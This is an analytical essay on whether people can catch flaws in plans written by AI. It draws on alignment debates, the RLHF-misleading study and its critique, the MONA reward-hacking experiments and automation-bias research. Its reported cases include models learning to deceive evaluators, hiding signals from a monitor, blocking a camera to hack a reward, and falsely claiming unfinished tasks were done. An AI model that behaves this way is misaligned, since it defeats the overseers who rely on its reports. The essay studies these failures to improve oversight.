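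Most plans for action in the world are fuzzy. A hospital might plan to shorten waiting times in its emergency department by moving nurses from the wards. It can measure waiting times, but that doesn't settle whether the plan is good, because some nurses might resign or patients on the wards might recover more slowly. If waiting times fall, the managers won't know what would have happened under a different plan. They might also agree on every fact but disagree about how many minutes of waiting are worth one resignation.

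A reviewer can sometimes make part of a plan crisp by testing it. The hospital could try the change on one shift, and the engineer could convert a copy of the database and compare the dates. But crisp work also contains fuzzy choices. One reader of Leike's newsletter pointed out that an AI doing research makes dozens of them, such as which results to plot and which patterns to mention, and that nobody could check them all. Leike replied that most of these choices don't matter much. That is probably true, but a reviewer who checks only a few could easily miss one that does.

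Leike wrote in 2026 that most research in his own field "is not very crisp" and takes research taste to evaluate. His team therefore started its automated researcher on scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people judge work they could not judge alone. Progress there would let the system move on to fuzzier problems. Carlsmith also wants to automate the more easily tested research first and use it to improve evaluation. The difficulty with both proposals is deciding whether a method that worked on measurable tasks also works on tasks whose results nobody can measure.

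Carlsmith adds that people seldom judge work only by reading it. Someone who can't follow the equations in a string theory textbook may still trust it because they know how professors write textbooks. We usually have good reason to think a colleague is honestly trying to do good work, but we may have less reason to think so of AI. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes systems that oversell their work, play down problems and stop early while claiming to have finished, mostly on larger and harder tasks. It reports one researcher's experience and doesn't measure how often this happens. If that experience is typical, AI systems' accounts of their own work are least trustworthy when the work is hardest to check.

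### Whether it matters who carries out the plan

One argument for human review is that an AI planner is harmless until somebody approves its plan. Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this in an online chat in September 2021. Ngo, an AI researcher, imagined a system that makes much better plans than any person but only writes them down for people to read. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked how it would choose which plans to show. If a superintelligent system designs microscopic machines, he said, it makes no obvious difference whether it sends the DNA sequences straight to a laboratory or a person reads them and retypes them into an email. On this view, the person adds safety only if they understand what the sequences will do.

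Yudkowsky argued that the danger comes from how hard a system has to work to find a plan. His example of a very safe planner was a one-line program that prints "Hey Richard, go save the world!" This plan is useless because Richard Ngo would not know how to carry it out. To write a useful one, a system would have to understand many complicated things and find a path through them to a particular result. Yudkowsky thought that any system able to do this would be very dangerous unless it was aiming for exactly the result people hoped for. He also thought that adding one line of code would be enough to make it carry out its plans itself.

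Yudkowsky conceded that a planner built to solve only hypothetical problems would be "noticeably less dangerous though still dangerous". Ngo tried to reduce the danger further by suggesting a system that outputs only a short outline, or one that spends 99% of its effort on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who will carry out the plan. Yudkowsky answered that if a system designing such machines spends even 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators, it is lethal.

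In a later list of reasons for pessimism, Yudkowsky argued that people cannot work out the consequences of a powerful plan by inspecting it. In his example, thirteenth-century engineers could study a correct design for an air conditioner and still not understand why the air comes out cold, because the design relies on facts about gases that they didn't know. He thought that human minds are also poorly understood, so a plan could influence people in ways they wouldn't foresee.

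A commenter on Raemon's *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a post about the same dispute, gave a simpler example. Someone asks an AI how to beat a chess grandmaster, and it answers, "ask the grandmaster how his trip to Madrid went". The question sounds like small talk, but the grandmaster had an affair in Madrid, so he takes it as a threat and loses on purpose. The person who approved the plan understood every word but didn't know it was blackmail.

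A cautious reviewer could refuse any plan whose workings she can't explain. In the same list, Yudkowsky replied that if people can foresee all the effects of an AI's plan, the AI must be much weaker than people in that field. His claim isn't true of mathematics, where people can follow many proofs that they could never have found. It is more plausible for plans that depend on unknown facts about the world. Even then, an able planner could teach the reviewer some of those facts, and she could test them, as the thirteenth-century engineers could have done by building one air conditioner and feeling whether it cooled the air.

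Yudkowsky was also considering an unusually demanding task, an act powerful enough to stop everyone else from building a dangerous AI. He doubted that any plan people could safely check would achieve that. Even if he is right, human review could still be useful for more modest tasks, such as improving a hospital rota.

### How rare good plans are

Raemon's post paraphrases a conversation with the alignment researcher John Wentworth about asking an AI that only answers questions for a plan to cure cancer. Wentworth says that most possible plans don't work, and that most of those that do involve acquiring power and resources. Most ways of doing that are hostile to human values, because human values are complicated and a plan has to get many details right to respect them. He thinks people expect about half of any 100 plans they request to be reasonable, when good ones are far rarer. On this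 view, the difficulty is in searching for powerful plans, whether the AI carries them out or only lists them.

The reviewer from the first section shows why it matters how rare good plans are. She catches 60% of bad plans and wrongly refuses 10% of good ones. If 50 of 100 plans are bad, she approves 20 bad plans and 45 good ones. If 99 are bad, she approves about 40 bad plans and probably the one good one. If she became strict enough to refuse 90% of good plans, with the same skill she would catch 99.8% of bad ones under the signal detection model used earlier.

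| Bad plans among those proposed | Bad plans among those she approves | The same, if she is much stricter |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 31% | 2% |
| 99% | 98% | 71% |

Strictness solves the problem when half the plans are good, but not when only one in a hundred is, and good plans could be much rarer than that. If only one plan in 100 million were good and each took ten hours to judge, a reviewer picking plans at random would need more than 100,000 years to find one. One reader of Raemon's post objected that nobody would search this way. A reviewer can say which of two bad plans is better, and the system can use such comparisons to improve. Researchers taught a simulated robot to do a backflip in a similar way, by asking people which of two attempts looked more like one. This avoids the long search only if people can tell when a plan is actually better rather than just better-looking.

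Wentworth and Leike debated this question over Leike's proposal that people could check alignment research done by AI. Wentworth argued that exponentially fewer ten-page documents are good alignment proposals than look good to a human evaluator, because the good ones have to meet a further, complicated requirement. For instance, if a proposal depends on 20 details that the evaluator can't check, and each is right 90% of the time, only 12% of the proposals that look good are sound.

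Another participant replied that this reasoning applies equally to proposals by people, and that the outcome must depend on how well evaluators can judge. Wentworth answered that a human author can observe their own thinking and so trust how they reached a proposal, while an AI could more easily fake a line of thought that people find convincing. The participant thought it obviously wrong to say that evaluation only becomes easier than production once the evaluator is almost perfect. Wentworth agreed that this was a crux.

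Leike accepted part of Wentworth's case, expecting that people would eventually find it very hard to tell good AI-written proposals from ones that only look good. He thought people probably can't screen out every bad proposal, even if they also reject many good ones, though they might manage it with the first systems able to do useful research. He was generally optimistic about the weaker claim that people with AI help are better at evaluating proposals than at producing them.

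He noted that rejecting good proposals matters less, because more computing power can produce more of them. But a reviewer who rejects nine out of ten good proposals has to read ten times as many proposals to accept the same number of good ones, which also gives her ten times as many chances to accept a bad one.

### Plans that nobody can write out in full

Even a perfect reviewer can check only what is written down, and a plan may be too long to write out in full. Another commenter on Raemon's post described a researcher who chooses each experiment based on the result of the last. If each experiment has three possible results, a complete plan for 20 experiments has to cover 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, sequences of results. A reviewer who read one sequence a minute would need about 6,600 years. The planner would also have to work out in advance what it would conclude from results that never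 occur.

The commenter argued that a planner faced with such a task can only give up, ask for each new observation and recommend one step at a time, or write a short plan that contains an instruction such as "do some science and digest the actual results". A reviewer who approves that instruction has mostly approved whoever will carry it out. If that is an AI, she needs to know whether it is trustworthy, which she can't learn from the plan.

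Several readers thought plans can be compressed further than this. A good chess coach could probably write a page of advice that would help one beginner beat another. Others doubted that even a chess book written by God would let a beginner beat Magnus Carlsen, since most of the skill is in calculating during the game. The original commenter accepted that some compression is possible, and thought very fast trial and error might be enough to cure cancer.

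This objection is decisive against approving a long project once, at the start, but much weaker against reviewing it in stages. Hospitals review in stages when they run a small trial before a large one, and Drexler proposes doing so with small steps and budgets. Staged review takes more of the reviewer's time, and it works only if no single stage does irreversible damage.

### Good at science, bad at seizing power

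In the comments on the post, Ngo replied to Raemon and Wentworth by replacing "cure cancer" with other goals, from beating a chess grandmaster and solving the Riemann hypothesis to founding a ten-trillion-dollar company and taking over the galaxy. The argument has the same form each time, but it clearly fails for chess, where programs search through moves and beat grandmasters without trying to acquire anything. Ngo was willing to concede the argument for taking over the galaxy, but he asked why curing cancer should be grouped with the dangerous goals.

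One reader suggested that a task is safer if it is easy and isolated from the real world. Another pointed out that people can restrict a chess program to legal moves, and a theorem prover to proofs, and know that no permitted output is catastrophic. No such list of safe outputs exists for running a company. Ngo accepted most of this but saw no reason to draw the line at one level of difficulty rather than at one ten times higher.

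His positive case is an argument from comparative advantage. Evolution shaped people to compete for power and hardly at all to do science. An AI trained mainly on science might therefore surpass people at science while remaining worse than them at seizing power, and people could safely use its help during that period. In their debate, Yudkowsky agreed that, in a broad sense, an AI that can do science is easier to build than one that can seize power. But he thought that people who don't know what the two skills have in common will overestimate the gap between them. He compared the skills to driving red cars and driving blue cars, since training a system to do one also trains it to do the other.

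Yudkowsky made a partial exception for theorems. If a machine-readable proof were enough to save the world, he said, he would immediately pursue one, because a fairly shallow system might find it. He thought science was more dangerous, partly because people have to judge the results, as Ngo had guessed, but also because doing science requires forming hypotheses about the real world and planning experiments in it.

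AI systems have since surpassed people at some of this mathematics. In September 2026, an internal OpenAI model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can develop a singularity in finite time, as Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports. The proof settled one of the Millennium Prize problems, and no catastrophe followed. Ngo expected AI could do this safely, but Yudkowsky had allowed for it too, so the result doesn't show which of them is right.

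It would be more informative to know whether such a model is weaker at other tasks. OpenAI described this one as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, its general-purpose model, which suggests that it is not a narrow theorem prover. Another OpenAI model's hack of Hugging Face suggests that skill at science and skill at breaking into computers are developing together. This counts somewhat against Ngo's argument, although stealing an answer key falls far short of seizing power.

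### A supervisor that knows what the planner knows

Christiano's answer to the ability gap is to give the reviewer an assistant as able as the planner. In December 2022, Christiano discussed this arrangement with Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture. A planning AI proposes actions, and its training rewards plans whose consequences people rate highly. A supervising AI helps people rate those consequences by answering questions about the plans, and its training rewards answers that people judge accurate. Both AIs are parts of one neural network and see the same data.

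Alfour doubted that the supervisor could judge the plans that matter most. Developers can't safely practise on plans powerful enough to be catastrophic, so the supervisor would have to judge plans unlike any in its training. Christiano asked why this would handicap only the supervisor, since the planner hasn't practised on such plans either. He argued that if the planner's training enables it to invent a new way of overpowering people, some mechanism must explain why the same training doesn't enable the supervisor to recognise it. Alfour suggested that the planner might learn by using tools, such as a calculator. Christiano replied that the supervisor would see the calculator's result too, and could give the planner a low rating beforehand if using the tool seemed risky.

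This is a good reply to the claim that a supervisor must have less information than the planner, but it doesn't show that the supervisor's answers will reveal the information it has. In the migration example, the network may have information implying that the dates will convert wrongly. The engineer asks whether the new database is correct. If people have always graded such answers by comparing row counts, the supervisor may learn to answer yes whenever the counts match. Christiano said that his own research focused on cases like this, where the planner has implicit knowledge that the supervisor doesn't use in its answers. He also said that supervision could fail if a model behaved well during training only in order to pursue other goals later.

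Alfour also worried that a planner and supervisor might work well together only until the planner built, or became part of, a larger system that nobody had aligned. Christiano thought this only moved the problem, because building the larger system would be one consequence of a plan, and the supervisor is supposed to evaluate consequences. Alfour answered that consequences become harder to see as systems grow more complex. They agreed that an AI with even a pencil and paper could do kinds of thinking that never take place inside its network, so a supervisor that shares the network might miss them.

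### Which premises evidence could settle

Each position depends on a claim about the world, and researchers can test some of these claims today.

| Claim | Who relies on it | Evidence that would bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided people can reject nearly every bad plan | The simplest version of the hopeful argument | How many planted flaws reviewers catch as plans get harder |
| People with AI help judge better than they produce | Leike | Aided reviewers' verdicts, compared with answers the researchers already know |
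| Good plans are very rare among those a reviewer sees | Wentworth | The results of plans from working systems, including rejected ones |
| Plans powerful enough to matter are beyond human understanding | Yudkowsky | Partial tests in fields where AI is already far ahead of people |
| Skill at science develops well before skill at seizing power | Ngo | Tests of each new model on both |
| A supervisor will report what the planner knows | Christiano | Networks trained on facts that researchers know and graders don't |

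Wentworth's arguments are about all possible plans, but a reviewer sees only the plans that a particular system selects. If half of a coding agent's plans turn out well, good plans are not rare among those an engineer reads, even if they are rare among all possible plans. Wentworth could reply that coding plans are too easy to count as evidence against his claim, and that good plans will become rare when tasks are hard enough. Researchers could check this by tracking how plans turn out on increasingly hard tasks, but only for tasks within current systems' abilities.

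Christiano and Alfour disagreed about how far such tests can be trusted. Christiano thought researchers can almost certainly study how systems cheat their evaluations in the laboratory, well before the cheating becomes dangerous. He gave a better than even chance that they can study deceptive systems the same way, if deception turns out to be a problem. He recommended methods that have no particular reason to fail when the stakes become catastrophic. Alfour expected methods that work in the laboratory to break by default once systems can use the internet and other tools. If Alfour is right, a reviewer who catches every planted flaw in a test may still miss the flaws in a stronger system's plans.

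## What happens when plans are selected or trained to win approval

Selection for approval can hide a plan's flaws even when the planner isn't deceptive. If a planner writes a hundred plans and the reviewer sees only the one people rate highest, that plan's flaws will probably be easy to miss, because plans with obvious flaws get low ratings. Training a model on people's ratings has a similar effect, because the model learns to write plans like the ones people approved. A reviewer may therefore catch a smaller share of the flaws in the plans she actually receives than in ordinary plans or plans with planted flaws.

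### Choosing the highest-rated plan

A simple model shows how much of a winning score to believe. The reviewer gives each plan a score *S*, the sum of the plan's true value *V* and her error *E*:

$$S = V + E.$$

Across all plans, *V* and *E* are independent and normally distributed with an average of zero. Their standard deviations are σ_V and σ_E. The reviewer scores *n* plans and picks the highest. If *mₙ* is the average of the largest of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution, then

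$$\text{expected winning score} = m_n\sqrt{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_E^2}, \qquad \text{expected true value of the winner} = m_n\,\frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_E^2}}.$$

The second formula follows from the first because, on average, a fraction σ_V²/(σ_V² + σ_E²) of any score is true value. For 100 plans, *mₙ* is about 2.5, so if σ_V and σ_E are both 1, the winning score is about 3.5, and half of it is error.

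| Plans compared | Standard deviation of error | Winning score | True value of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 3 | 7.9 | 0.8 |

Selection is still useful in this model, since the winner is worth 1.8 and an average plan is worth 0. The reviewer goes wrong only if she takes the winner's score of 3.5 at face value. If she knows how large her errors usually are, she can halve every score and be right on average. On a fuzzy task, her errors may be much larger. In the last row of the table, 90% of the winning score is error, and the winner has about a one in five chance of being worse than an average plan.

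Normal distributions make very large errors extremely rare, which may be too optimistic. Suppose one plan in a hundred contains a feature that adds 10 to its score whatever its true value. In the database migration, this might be the row-count check, if it convinces the engineer that nothing can go wrong. With both standard deviations at 1, comparing more plans can now make the choice worse. The best-rated of 10 plans has an average true value of about 1.0, but the best-rated of 100 averages only about 0.8. This is because the larger group has a 63% chance of including at least one plan with such a feature, and a plan that has it nearly always wins.

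Errors have heavy tails when extreme ones are far more common than a normal distribution predicts. If the reviewer's errors follow a power law while the plans' true values are normally distributed, comparing more plans keeps exposing her to larger errors. The winning score keeps rising, but the winner's expected true value falls back towards zero, which is what she would get by picking at random. If instead a few plans are far better than the rest and her errors are modest, very high scores mostly reflect real value and selection works well. Whether a long search helps therefore depends on whether the highest scores come mostly from excellent plans or from overrated ones.

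One remedy is quantilization, the researcher Jessica Taylor's idea of aiming for a good score instead of the best one. Filan (2025) discusses it in *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*. If the reviewer picks at random from the top tenth of the 100 plans, her chance of getting the trick falls from 63% to about 10%, and the expected true value rises from 0.8 to 1.1. Filan also notes that it is difficult to know how high to aim before tricks become too likely.

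Training can make the problem worse because it changes which plans the model writes. In the example, 1% of all plans contain the trick, but 63% of the winners do. A model that learns to imitate the winners would soon put the trick in most of its plans, even though no one meant to reward it.

### Models trained on human ratings

Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model called a reward model learns to predict the ratings, and training adjusts the first model to earn higher predicted ratings. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence that this training can weaken human review.

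The researchers trained models on two tasks and asked people to judge answers the models gave before and after training. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide whether the chosen answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote a short program, and ten students with experience in Python had ten minutes to judge it. They could run the program and write their own tests. The researchers knew the correct answers, so they could measure how often the evaluators caught wrong ones.

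| Task | Change in human approval | Detection rate before training | Detection rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained for the task | +6.0 points | 59% | 35% |
| Questions, reward model trained on general chatbot ratings | +9.4 points | 53% | 30% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 70% | 52% |

The models' answers became little or no more accurate. Evaluators who judged programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work, so they weren't getting lazy. Its faulty programs were more tangled, with fewer separate functions, so the evaluators relied more on tests, and some faulty programs passed every test an evaluator wrote. During training, the researchers had rewarded the model when its program passed the two easiest tests for a problem. They chose this rule to imitate the evaluators, who typically wrote two or three simple tests.

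Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) have since undermined half of this in a follow-up, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They inspected the code and found that it cut each passage from an average of about 5,000 tokens (fragments of words) to about 480. In 86–88% of cases, the remaining text was not enough to answer the question. The code gave the reward model none of the passage. As a result, the model in training could seldom work out the right answer, and the reward model could score arguments only on how good they sounded.

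Chandna and colleagues reran the training with the general reward model and gave both models the full passage. They also used a newer model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original training. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model. The code had cut that model's problem descriptions in about a third of cases.

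The question-answering results therefore can't show that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading. The programming result still stands, but it rests on ten evaluators and a flawed set-up. Wen and colleagues defended the missing information as realistic because human evaluators often lack information too, but their paper had not mentioned that it was missing. Their defense is reasonable for plan review. An engineer who approves migration plans without ever looking at a converted date is much like a reward model that never sees the passage. If her approvals train the planner, it will learn what sounds safe to someone who can't check. The repaired experiment suggests that giving the judge the facts would help.

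Wen and colleagues' own data support this. When they trained models on whether answers were correct, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in products that companies optimised for users' ratings. But they doubt that the original experiment shows how strong the effect is when paid annotators give the ratings.

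Other experiments have found milder forms of the effect. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compares a model before and after RLHF. After training, more than 80% of its answers received the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. In a marketplace test, it also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). The same training can therefore increase both satisfaction and misleading language, although more vague wording doesn't necessarily mean a lower detection rate.

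Training a model to persuade has had uneven results. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), using a reward model to make chatbots more persuasive about politics raised an open-source model's effect from about 6 percentage points to about 9, enough to match or beat the much larger GPT-4o. For models that leading companies had already trained extensively, the average gain was only 0.63 points. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), training on examples of persuasive text increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations, but further training on preferences between answers added nothing. The researchers had not preregistered this analysis. Both studies measured opinions, and people may defend a political opinion more stubbornly than they scrutinise a plan. Still, the results count against assuming that each round of optimisation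 makes a model more convincing.

### Rewarding foresight instead of results

Training on results instead of approval can also go wrong, because an agent can corrupt the results, as the factories in Christiano's story did when they colluded with their auditors. In *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) try to prevent one version of this problem, reward hacking that needs several steps. Reward hacking occurs when an agent earns a high reward in a way its designer would not want.

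In the migration, an agent could first propose row counts as the test of success and then carry out a sloppy conversion that passes. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up all the rewards that follow an action, so it reinforces the weak test because the weak test makes later success easier. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", removes that link. At step *i*, the two methods reward

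$$\text{ordinary training: } r_i + r_{i+1} + \dots + r_T, \qquad \text{MONA: } r_i + A_i,$$

where *r* is the immediate reward at each step, *T* is the last step, and *A* is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. Under MONA, the agent gains from the weak test only if the engineer thinks it is a good test. She doesn't have to suspect a trick. She only has to rate the weak test below a better one.

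Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three settings. In one, a version of Google's Gemini model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, and its code did badly on tests it had not seen. With MONA, it earned less measured reward but wrote better code, although the overseer's ratings worked the same way in both cases.

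In the second setting, the model summarised made-up loan applications and then decided from each summary alone whether to approve the loan. The researchers arranged the data so that the applicant's nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, it scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

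The third was a small grid in which an agent had to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. If it blocked the camera, it could push in two boxes and collect the reward twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the original data that the agent hacked 91.5% of the time after ordinary training. Under MONA, it never hacked and did as intended 99.9% of the time.

These settings are simple, and the researchers built them to provoke hacking. In the grid, the approval also came from a policy that already behaved correctly. Heath replaced that policy with an imperfect approver trained on examples. In the best run, the agent still never hacked, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. An agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack. Heath also trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with roughly a million in the original, so it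 is unclear whether longer training would restore the good behaviour or the hacking.

MONA's main limitation for plan review is that it doesn't prevent hacks that take only one step. Writing a whole plan for a person to rate is a single step, so the agent still gains by making the plan look better than it is. David Lindner, one of MONA's creators, tells Filan that RLHF as companies usually practise it is already a kind of MONA, because it rewards one response at a time. MONA would help when an agent works in stages and could use an early stage to weaken a later check, but it wouldn't help the engineer notice that a persuasive plan is bad.

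Farquhar and colleagues discuss a proposal by other researchers to train models on ratings that people give after seeing a simulated outcome of an action. This should make empty flattery less rewarding, but it also restores the reward for arranging a good-looking outcome. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decisions that a fixed copy of the loan model went on to make, hidden signals of nationality returned. If developers judge plans by their results to avoid rewarding persuasion, they may therefore end up rewarding tampering instead.

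Better forecasts don't necessarily solve this. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an overseer who asks a prediction market how well each loan summary will do. Traders might spot the hidden signal and forecast a high score, and the overseer would approve the trick without knowing about it. Filan concludes that the dangerous overseer is one who can foresee that a plan will produce a good result but not that it will do so by bad means. An overseer who foresees neither won't reward the trick, and one who foresees both will reject it. Lindner thinks the middle case is less likely than the extremes, but an engineer who trusts an AI's forecasts without understanding them would be in that position.

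MONA also reduces performance, because the agent can't learn good strategies whose value its overseer doesn't see. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37, which the program AlphaGo played in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players at first took it for a blunder, but it turned out to be brilliant. The researchers think MONA would make such a move difficult or impossible to learn, and they don't recommend the method for today's systems, whose mistakes people can usually still detect and fix.

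Filan, who follows computer Go, thinks this example is more favourable to MONA than it seems. Commentators found move 37 strange but didn't dismiss it, and Lee thought about it for a long time, so a strong player might have approved it after some reflection. Lindner hopes that MONA could produce systems well above human level because he finds research proposals much easier to judge than to think of, which is the disputed premise of the hopeful argument. Filan suggests measuring how much easier judging is in Go by training a program with a good amateur's judgement as the approval and seeing how far it surpasses the amateur.

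### Errors that collect where reviewers don't look

Selection for approval matters most when a mistaken approval can't be undone. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, examines such a case. Several AI companies favour using AI agents to research whether the next generation of AI is safe. People would combine the agents' results into an overall safety assessment and decide whether to release the new system. The paper argues that the assessment could be convincing and badly wrong even if the agents aren't scheming (secretly pursuing goals of their own).

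Bowkis and colleagues' central argument is that if training shapes the agents' research to win people's approval, the remaining errors will be mostly of the kind people miss. Review alone has this effect to some extent. If a body of research starts with 100 glaring errors and 100 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 95 of the glaring ones and 20 of the subtle ones, 85 errors remain and 80 of them are subtle. Human research is also reviewed, and human researchers also learn what reviewers like. Bowkis and colleagues claim only that this pressure is stronger for agents. That is plausible, since training can compare far more attempts than a scientist makes in a career, but the most direct test of the idea was Wen and colleagues' experiment, and only its programming results have held up.

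They also expect agents to make unfamiliar mistakes. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the AI being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this. But people can learn to look for a strange mistake after seeing it a few times, so this reason should weaken with experience unless each new model brings new kinds of mistakes. Agents also make familiar mistakes, such as the sign error that led OpenAI to withdraw three mathematics manuscripts.

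The argument from correlated outputs is stronger, because it would hold even if every reviewer were excellent. Research papers, like Drexler's AI critics, add little to one another if they share a blind spot. If ten papers support the safety of a new system but all depend on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 5%, however many more papers use the same assumption. Agents that share the same training are likely to share assumptions, and reviewers may not know which. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that human fields have the same problem. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely believed that light travels through an invisible aether. But physicists could run an experiment that exposed the mistake without endangering anyone, while a laboratory that releases a dangerous AI because of a mistaken assessment may not be able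 to correct it.

Agents will also produce more research than people can read carefully, which adds errors and shortens each review. A laboratory could reduce this problem by having its agents spend most of their time repeating and challenging earlier results instead of producing new ones. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that agents could periodically condense what they have learned into a few new studies for people to read. To check that nothing important was missing, a second agent would try to predict the original conclusions from the condensed version alone. That would save reviewers' time, but a faithful summary would repeat any errors in the original conclusions.

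Finally, the most speculative reason Bowkis and colleagues give is that the case for the safety of a very capable AI may rest on arguments that no person can follow. The proof checker Lean can verify a proof that nobody has read, but no such program exists for a claim like "this model will behave honestly after release". For now, they say, many of the agents' errors are fairly easy to catch. They cite company reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and that GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing 29% of them. Models are more likely to cheat on such tasks than in ordinary work, and the figures don't measure how often people fail to notice the misbehavior.

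An earlier post, *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to*, is more hopeful about the same plan. It argues that people can train a good researcher without knowing the right answer, as long as they can recognise good habits, such as changing one's mind in response to evidence and pointing out important uncertainties. It suggests that they practise on questions about which they have no strong opinion, such as how student loan policies affect university enrolment. An agent with good habits could then reach conclusions that its graders could not.

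One commenter objected that the worry was about bad work that is hard to distinguish from good work, and had found that correcting a language model's mathematics often took longer than doing it alone. The post's author replied that agents trained to find subtle mistakes would find them in their own work, to the extent that people can identify such mistakes. This is a large concession, because an error that graders can't identify doesn't affect the agent's training. The author also accepts that the method fails if agents come to aim at approval itself, which is the effect of training that Bowkis and colleagues fear.

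Both sides propose similar tests. The post suggests withholding everything published after 2020 from an agent and seeing whether it can rediscover later findings. Bowkis and colleagues would give agents research problems that people solved after the agents' training data ended, or questions whose answers experts can judge and other people can't. In each case, researchers can check the agent's work against an answer that doesn't depend on how convincing the work is.

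Bowkis and colleagues also suggest asking one agent to hide errors in a set of papers while a team tries to find them. This would show which deliberately hidden errors people miss, but errors that arise from training may be different. Wen and colleagues tested a detection method that reads a model's internal activity. It had been almost perfect at spotting faulty programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than guessing on faulty programs from their own RLHF-trained model.

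## Experiments on people who check automated advice

Training can make an AI's mistakes harder to see, but people also miss mistakes that training hasn't obscured. Psychologists have studied this for decades, mostly in cockpits, control rooms and hospitals. In a typical experiment, a person works with an automated aid that is usually right. The researchers arrange for the aid to be wrong a few times and count how many of its errors the person catches.

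### Why better automation makes worse supervisors

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described the basic difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She was writing mainly about industrial plants where engineers had automated whatever they could and left the operators to watch the controls and take over if something went wrong.

Both jobs need skills that people lose when a machine does the work. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while a novice makes it swing back and forth around the target. An experienced operator who spends long enough only watching becomes a novice again. But operators usually have to take over when the plant is behaving strangely, which takes more skill than usual. Their knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades, because people build and keep such knowledge by using it. Bainbridge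 worried that the automated plants of her time depended on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation wouldn't have. She concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the most spending on training.

Later research on pilots supports her. Inside Science's *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots' Performance* (2014) reports a study by NASA psychologist Stephen Casner indicating that pilots who rely too much on automation can lose the thinking skills they need in unexpected situations. The same could happen to people who review plans. An engineer who has moved many databases by hand knows that dates often convert wrongly, but if agents write all future migration plans, the next engineer may never learn to check the dates.

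Monitoring an automated system is also hard in itself. Citing earlier experiments, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person can't keep watching for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Some plants made operators write down readings to keep them alert, but people can write down numbers without noticing them. The half-hour limit doesn't apply directly to plan review, because each plan arrives with a request for a decision. The nearest equivalent is approval fatigue, in which users of coding agents take less care as the number of requests grows.

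Bainbridge pointed out that a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions. The operator can't follow the calculations as they happen and can judge only whether the results seem acceptable. She called this "an impossible task". If people have to check the details, she argued, the computer must decide by methods and at a speed they can follow, even if that is less efficient. MONA involves a similar tradeoff because it gives up strategies whose value the overseer can't see.

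But Bainbridge was writing about industrial plants that could go wrong within seconds. She thought people could be impressive problem solvers when they had enough time, and a reviewer who reads a plan before any work starts often has that time. *Ironies of Automation* is an argument illustrated with examples, and it doesn't estimate how many errors a supervisor would miss.

### Missing a problem and following bad advice

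*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in a simple flight simulator. Eighty students used a joystick to track a moving target while they watched four gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker. Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and gave instructions for responding to them. They knew the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. Over 100 events, the aid was right 88 times, failed to announce an event 6 times and gave a wrong instruction 6 times.

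The students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while those without it missed only 0.18. Psychologists call this an omission error, in which a person overlooks a problem because the machine didn't flag it. The students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although the gauges or map contradicted them. This is a commission error. These students detected only about 35% of the wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

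A person reviewing a plan can make both errors. If the migration plan omits the risk that the dates might convert wrongly and the engineer overlooks it, she makes an omission error. If she accepts the plan's claim that matching row counts make it safe to delete the old database, without looking at any dates, she makes a commission error.

The students guessed that the aid's instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so excessive faith in the aid doesn't explain these results. Students who thought the aid was meant to take over responsibility for the monitoring made more errors of both kinds. People can therefore know that a machine makes mistakes and still act as if they weren't responsible for finding them.

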